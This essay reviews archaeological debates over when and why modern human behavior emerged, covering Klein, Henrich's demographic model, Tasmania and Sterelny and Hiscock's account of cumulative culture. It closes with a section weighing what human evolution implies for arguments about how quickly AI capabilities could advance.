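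Blombos comes much closer to meeting Klein's standard, but Klein remains unconvinced. By 2017, according to Stibbard-Hawkes, Klein accepted only pictures and beads that someone had "carefully cut, carved and ground" as clear evidence, which excludes natural shells with a hole in them. That requirement seems too strict. Making a hole in a shell takes less work than grinding a disk out of ostrich eggshell, but a string of either would serve equally well as an ornament. Klein's better argument is that the finds are rare, since most Middle Stone Age sites have no proposed symbols at all.

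An experiment with capuchin monkeys supports his caution about engraved lines. In a commentary on Stibbard-Hawkes's article, Claudio Tennie and Ronald Planer describe how researchers in the 1990s gave the monkeys clay, paint, sticks and stones. Without any training, the monkeys painted marks and scratched parallel lines that served no practical purpose. Archaeologists who found such lines in a cave might well call them symbolic. This is a serious problem for interpreting one-off finds like the carved shell from Java as symbolic, but less of a problem for a design that people repeated for thousands of years.

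### What living foragers would leave behind

The rarity of early symbolic objects is weak evidence that people seldom made them if few would have survived. To estimate how many would survive, Stibbard-Hawkes used ethnographers' lists of the possessions of three African peoples who lived mainly by hunting and gathering at the time: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congolese rainforest and the G//ana of Botswana. The lists contain 256 kinds of object made from 48 materials. Stibbard-Hawkes classed each material as durable or perishable and counted an object as symbolic if it was decorated, worn as ornament, used for music or play, or had no practical purpose. This definition was deliberately broad, so it should overstate the symbolic evidence these groups would leave.

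About a third of the objects contained a durable part, mostly because of metal, glass and plastic obtained through trade. People in the Middle Stone Age had none of these, so the table gives the estimated chance that an object made without traded materials would contain a durable part.

| People | Kinds of object recorded | Symbolic objects | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 97 | 6% | 10% |
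| Hadza | 90 | 13% | 19% |
| G//ana | 69 | 34% | 22% |

Only seven kinds of symbolic object passed the test. One was a rattle, and nobody would recognize its eggshell fragments as part of an instrument. Five of the others used beads, which in four cases were made of ostrich eggshell. The last was a ritual horn that the Mbuti more often make from wood, and a settlement typically has just one. The Mbuti also make patterned bark cloth, body paint and seed necklaces, all of which rot. The Hadza have traditionally strung beads made from twigs, tubers and acacia pods. Neither group digs elaborate graves or marks them. Stibbard-Hawkes concludes that the Mbuti would probably fail some tests of modern cognition, even though they have complex myths, music and language like everyone else.

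Wood normally rots, but unusual conditions sometimes preserve it. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, archaeologists found logs that someone had shaped and joined about 476,000 years ago. The lead researcher had not thought that anyone before *Homo sapiens* could plan such work.

The study shows that a people can have a rich symbolic life and leave almost no trace of it, but not that a whole continent could do so for 150,000 years. Its percentages are based on kinds of object, not the number people made, and a single necklace can contain hundreds of eggshell beads. If each population had only a one-in-three chance of leaving a recognizable ornament, the chance that ten unrelated populations would all leave none would be less than 2 percent. The true figure would be higher, because real neighbors share habits and materials and archaeologists have to find what survives. Still, the longer and more widespread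 an absence is, the harder it is to explain by decay.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny admits to having relied too readily on missing evidence in the past. In *Inferences from absences*, Sterelny (2025) sets three conditions for concluding from missing evidence that people lacked an ability. Archaeologists must have sampled the region reasonably well, people there must have had a good reason to use the ability if they had it, and regular use must have left at least some visible traces.

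Between about 1 million and 800,000 years ago, people left stone tools in many regions and habitats, but no sign that they put handles on any of them. Handles make tools safer and more powerful almost everywhere, all known foragers use them, and many tools with handles have distinctive stone parts. Sterelny therefore thinks that people at that time did not regularly make tools with handles and probably could not.

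The same reasoning is less secure for symbols, because a necklace can be made of almost anything. Sterelny's best case is the South African coast between about 150 and 100 ka. Archaeologists have explored it fairly well, it may have supported a dense population, and shells were plentiful. Later people there wore shells, which are durable and come in distinct types, so they make good signals to strangers who share the same customs. Sterelny infers that the earlier inhabitants did not use symbols this way, perhaps because they lived in smaller, less connected groups and had fewer strangers to signal to.

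People in Morocco, however, were wearing shell beads during the same period. The absence of beads in South Africa therefore can't mean that *Homo sapiens* in general hadn't yet evolved the ability, unless the two populations differed in some important inherited way. The simpler explanation is that they lived differently.

### Inventions that came and went

More than two decades after McBrearty and Brooks, Scerri and Will (2023) agreed in *The revolution that still isn't* that there had been no revolution, but rejected much of their predecessors' alternative account. They reviewed the African evidence by region and tested three popular ideas: that modern behavior is a package, that it built up gradually across the whole continent, and that it directly reflects changes in the brain.

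None of the three held up. Decades of research failed to find a point at which the full set of modern behaviors appears. Innovations arrived at different times in different regions and often did not last. Some places changed little for long periods, and later people often did not build on earlier inventions. McBrearty and Brooks had proposed a slow accumulation, whereas Scerri and Will describe many separate local histories, with innovations beginning to accumulate only after many millennia.

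Some of the clearest examples come from southern Africa, and *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) describes several of them. At Varsche River, from about 90 to 80 ka, people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way to improve it for toolmaking. After that, the site looks much like others in the region. The Still Bay tradition, to which the Blombos beads belong, lasted from about 75 to 70 ka and included carved bone and finely worked stone spearheads. The later Howiesons Poort tradition had small, standardized stone tips instead, and beads of ostrich eggshell rather than seashell.

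These losses are hard to reconcile with any theory that ties behavior closely to the brain. When the people of southern Africa stopped making Still Bay spearheads, they had presumably not lost the genes for making them. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout but expressed them differently depending on their circumstances, especially how large and well connected their populations were. They also note that the link between modern anatomy and modern behavior has weakened for the whole period since about 300 ka. This also counts against McBrearty and Brooks, who tied the new behavior to the arrival of a new kind of human.

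Klein could reply that early inventions kept disappearing, whereas art and ornament became common after about 50 ka and stayed common, and that a change in the brain could explain why they lasted. If such a change was the cause, the shift from the Middle to the Later Stone Age, which he places at about that date, should be fairly sharp.

The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *No sudden upheaval* (2026) reports gradual change in small quartz tools from Umhlatuzana, a well-excavated rock shelter in eastern South Africa. Between about 50 and 20 ka, the people who used the shelter slowly changed their tools, their methods and their choice of stone, and old and new features coexisted for a long time. Much of the new toolmaking recombined techniques they already used, such as splitting quartz pebbles on an anvil. The transition happened at different times at other sites in southern Africa. This evidence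 concerns stone tools rather than symbols, and Umhlatuzana is far from Klein's key site in Kenya. But a population that had just become far more inventive should not have needed 30,000 years to change its toolkit.

### Whether to keep the term "behavioral modernity"

If there was no package and no clear starting date, the term "behavioral modernity" may mislead more than it helps. Archaeologists first based the list of modern traits on what they had found in Upper Paleolithic Europe. McBrearty and Brooks revised the list to better fit the African evidence, but any such list favors the region it comes from. People in a rainforest have little use for bone needles, for example, so the Mbuti might fail such a test even though they are fully human.

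Choosing symbols as the one decisive trait does not solve the problem. A standard based on the symbols that *Homo sapiens* made will naturally favor *Homo sapiens*, and some Neanderthals also meet it if researchers apply it evenly. The archaeologist John Shea, in his American Scientist article *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, cites João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico, who argue that Neanderthal pigments, beads and burials undermine the idea of a modernity unique to our species. The term "modernity" also encourages archaeologists to sort each site into modern or not modern, and to treat every early bead as a sign that someone had become modern, which makes little sense if the behaviors came and went independently.

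Shea would drop the concept of behavioral modernity and instead study how variable people's behavior was. This avoids ranking ancient people against a European ideal, but part of the old problem remains, because researchers still have to decide which behaviors to count before they can measure variation.

Others would keep the term but give it a more modest meaning. For Sterelny and Hiscock, people became behaviorally modern when their way of life fell within the range that ethnographers have recorded among mobile foragers. They think this had happened by some point between about 57 and 14 ka, if not earlier. A possible exception is very large joint projects, such as long fish weirs and boats that took hundreds of days of skilled work, because all the evidence for them comes from the past 12,000 years. Sterelny and Hiscock define modernity without reference to the brain, and their definition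 allows different regions to become modern at different times.

Meneganzin (2025), in *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity*, also argues against abandoning the concept, though she would accept refining and perhaps renaming it. Her main reason is that the critics have not explained away the transition itself. At 300 ka, people ground pigment and carried obsidian across the Rift Valley, but as far as anyone knows they made no beads, engravings or pictures. By 50 ka, people in Africa and Asia had made all three.

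## The case that culture, not brain size, set the pace

Beads, engravings and pictures could have appeared without any change in the brain if people began to have more opportunities to learn from one another. Making a bow or a fitted coat takes more knowledge than anyone could work out alone. Researchers call such knowledge cumulative culture because people build it up over generations. It can grow or shrink while brains stay the same.

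### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004) turned this idea into a formula in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose that N people learn a skill such as net-making by trying to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short, typically by an amount α (alpha). Their results also vary, by an amount β (beta), so a few lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied. The next generation then copies the best of those learners.

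Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. In a group of N people, the best is on average β × ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learners who copy that person typically lose α, but the long upper tail makes their average result better than their most common one by 0.577β. Adding these together gives the change from one generation to the next:

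change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill grows only if N, the number of people learning from one another, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. N must be more than about 616 if α/β is 7, and more than about 1,674 if it is 8.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich excluded children and older people, allowed for the different work of men and women, and estimated that about 800 people shared any given craft. With β set at 1, a group of that size gains 0.26 per generation in average skill at a task with an α of 7, but loses 0.74 at a harder task with an α of 8. With 4,000 learners, skill at the harder task would improve too. A population that becomes small and isolated should therefore lose its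 most difficult skills and keep the easier ones.

The Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, while people on the Australian mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period. The cold, wet climate is a poor explanation for the small toolkit, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar climate and used bows, nets and barbed spears.

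Henrich assumed that people everywhere have the same ability to learn. That is reasonable for Tasmanians and mainland Australians, but the dispute over the lag is about whether earlier people could learn as well as later ones. In the formula, α and β depend partly on the brain. A mutation that made people slightly better learners, and so lowered α/β from 8 to 7, would help as much as a 2.7-fold increase in population. The model therefore shows that larger networks could have produced modern behavior without a change in the brain, but it doesn't show that they did.

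### Population and the timing of modern behavior

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, extended the model to many groups with people moving between them. In the simulation, people first learned from a parent and could then learn from someone more skilled. Beyond about 50 groups, adding more made little difference to skill, which depended mainly on how densely the groups lived and how far people moved. When one region had ten times the density of its neighbor, its people remained more skilled for all 100 generations, even though migrants crossed between the two.

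The team then looked at genetic estimates of population size, which suggested that Europe at the start of the Upper Paleolithic was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been when modern behavior first appeared there. Population density could therefore explain, without any change in the brain, why such behavior appeared early in Africa, faded, and came later to Europe. According to Stone Pages, the team did not rule out a biological change but thought none was necessary.

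*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputed both the models and the evidence. Its first objection was that the result depends on whom people copy. If children learn only from their parents, or everyone copies the most common behavior, larger populations have no advantage. Studies of small societies suggest that parents are often the main teachers.

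Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already allowed for this. If a share p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, the whole formula is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of people needed stays the same, as long as children on average match their parents. They also cited field studies in which people learned first from their parents and later from more successful neighbors. Their argument is stronger on this point, because the population effect disappears only if nobody ever seeks out an expert.

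Tasmania is weaker evidence than it first appears. Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only type of artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which is harder. Henrich's model predicts that they would lose the harder skills and keep the easier ones. Henrich suspects that the bone tools were used to sew warm clothes, a more demanding craft, but clothes rarely survive. The reply to Vaesen and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper.

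Vaesen's team also cites newer genetic estimates, based on more of the genome, in which Africa's population was shrinking between 90 and 75 ka and Europe's was at a low point when the Upper Paleolithic began. If these are right, Powell's match between population density and behavior doesn't hold in either place. But such estimates are coarse, and they don't measure how often neighboring groups met.

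Surveys of recent peoples give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for complex technology. Only two supported population size, and both dealt with food producers. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013) likewise found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. In the surveys of hunter-gatherers discussed in *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of running short of food or other resources predicts toolkits better than population density does. This is a problem for the theory, because everyone alive at 50 ka was a hunter-gatherer.

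Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies used census figures, whereas the model concerns everyone who shares information, which for foragers may include many neighboring groups. They add that in laboratory experiments, larger and better-connected groups are better at preserving and improving skills. The point about census figures is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test against the distant past. Nobody can count who was in contact with whom 50,000 years ago, so a supporter can attribute almost any mismatch with the evidence to contacts that left no trace.

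### How behavior came apart from inborn ability

Sterelny and Hiscock see population as one part of a longer process. They think early human ways of life reflected fairly closely what individuals were born able to do. Later ways of life depended more and more on what earlier generations had learned, so behavior could change while inborn ability stayed the same.

Sterelny and Hiscock put more weight on contact between groups than on population size. Crowding alone may only make neighbors compete, as it would among great apes, whose groups seldom mix peacefully. Human foragers visit, trade and gather for rituals, and a typical forager sees hundreds of people make tools over a lifetime. According to one well-known theory, brain size limits how many relationships a person can keep track of, which would have kept earlier humans in smaller networks. Sterelny and Hiscock doubt this, because names,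 kinship terms, dress and stories greatly reduce how much people have to remember.

Children's learning matters too. In recent forager societies, children aged about 4 to 12 spend most of the day in mixed-age playgroups, often with small versions of adult tools and little supervision. By their early teens they lack only the hardest skills. Children can learn this way only if adults can find enough food to support years of play and predators have learned to stay away from people. Spare food also gives adults time to experiment. A weak bow is worse than a good javelin, for example, so hunters must practice a lot before switching improves their hunting, and people short of food don't have the time.

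Each invention also makes others easier. A glue that holds a point on a spear will hold a blade in a knife, and people who can make twine can more easily make nets, snares, rafts and fitted clothes. Finally, culture changes how people think. Much of the human brain's development happens after birth, so outside influences can shape it. Reading, for example, is a recent invention, yet practiced readers do it without effort. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn even language and imitation largely through culture. Sterelny and Hiscock call this view controversial and rely only on the more modest claim that learning from others affects how people think.

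Klein objected that social explanations are circular because they don't explain why society changed. Sterelny and Hiscock accept the circularity and treat it as the mechanism. Kinship systems, exchange and shared rituals keep groups in touch, and that contact helps the groups preserve and develop those customs. They write that the relationship is "not cause and effect, but co-evolution". This process doesn't need a sudden trigger, because a small gain in either contact or customs allows a small gain in the other.

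Feedback only partly answers this objection, because it can explain how change accelerated but not why it did so after about 100 ka rather than 100,000 years earlier. If Henrich's model is right, networks should grow before technological change speeds up, and this can be tested. The obsidian at Olorgesailie fits that order, since people were moving it across the landscape long before the first known beads. But the interval is some 150,000 years, which is a long delay if larger networks were the cause.

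Sterelny and Hiscock also concede it is almost certain that *Homo heidelbergensis* had skills beyond the reach of the earliest members of the genus, and that later, larger-brained people surpassed their ancestors in turn. Prepared stone cores and tools with handles are rare before the Middle Stone Age, and Sterelny and Hiscock allow that such work may have been at the limit of what people could then manage. But they suggest it could also be rare because, when only a few people in a small, isolated group know a difficult skill, a few unlucky deaths can wipe it out. They apply similar reasoning to Neanderthals, who seem to have lived in smaller and less connected groups. They conclude that social and environmental causes are sufficient, so a late change in the brain is possible but not needed as an explanation.

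### Human evolution in arguments about AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence use human evolution to predict how quickly machines will improve. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have science and cities and chimpanzees do not. These writers argue that if a modest gain in brainpower made so much difference, an AI slightly more capable than people could soon far surpass them. A more technical version of the argument is that training might produce an AI that begins to learn by itself, much faster than training improves it, a predicted change called a "sharp left turn". Human brains likewise evolved slowly and then acquired new abilities far faster than evolution could have supplied them.

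The fossils count against the simple version of the argument, since behavior changed most after brains had stopped growing, and Neanderthals had large brains but no comparable change in behavior. The argument would be much stronger if Klein were right that a single mutation transformed behavior, because a small change in the brain would then have had an enormous effect. Anyone who uses human evolution to make this argument is therefore relying on a late change in the brain for which there is little direct evidence.

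Even a real leap in human evolution might not mean that AI will make one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length the researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up culture, so simple changes could have made them much better at these things. AI developers select for useful abilities from the start, so they should have fewer easy gains left.

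Others reply that humans pulled ahead because they began to improve through culture instead of through genes. *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (berglund, 2020) argues that human evolution is a good analogy for AI only if AI goes through a similar switch, perhaps by rewriting its own code or through rapid coordination among many systems. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) points to language and cumulative invention, and calls the gap between humans and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated".

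Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than evolution. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, almost all of that learning died with the animal. Even if only one part in 10,000 now survives, Pope estimates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no comparable amount of discarded learning to save, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete.

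Pope's emphasis on culture fits the archaeology better than an appeal to brain size does, but the proposed speedup does not fit. Sterelny and Hiscock find signs of cumulative learning well before *Homo sapiens*, in hand axes, the control of fire and the settlement of unfamiliar habitats across Eurasia. If passing on knowledge made progress 100,000 times faster, technology should have advanced rapidly then. Instead it changed slowly for hundreds of thousands of years, and people repeatedly lost what they had invented. Henrich's formula suggests this happened because copying loses knowledge as well as preserving it, and in a small group the losses can exceed the gains. Vinding's "zero-to-one" idea has the same difficulty, since the record shows no single moment when accumulation began.

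Critics of Pope's essay add that many animals pass on some of what they learn, for instance when the young imitate their parents. Some learning therefore outlived the animals that acquired it long before humans appeared, so something else must have changed. It may have been symbolic language, or culture itself becoming a kind of evolution, with ideas competing and spreading from brain to brain. We can't be sure that AI training lacks the trigger for human culture if we don't know what the trigger was. The archaeology supports this caution because it shows when some inventions appeared but seldom why they lasted.

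The critics also suspect that AI does have wasted learning to recover. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could follow a new explanation in one conversation but retained nothing of it in the next. In the comments under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one person objected that nobody knew how to keep improving a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without limit. Another replied that this would not be hard in some kinds of mathematics, where a model could practice by proving theorems.

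Since Pope wrote, developers have begun training models to work through long chains of reasoning, which looks more like an animal learning during its life. Developers can adjust a model according to the content of its reasoning, whereas evolution could not write an animal's experiences into its genes.

Pope described two ways a rapid takeoff could happen: AI could help with AI research, or it could gather its own training data. The first is already under way, as AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Pope expected either route to bring a smaller jump than culture brought to humans, because neither would suddenly make learning hundreds or thousands of times faster. That forecast depends on how AI research works, and it can't be tested with evidence from the human past.
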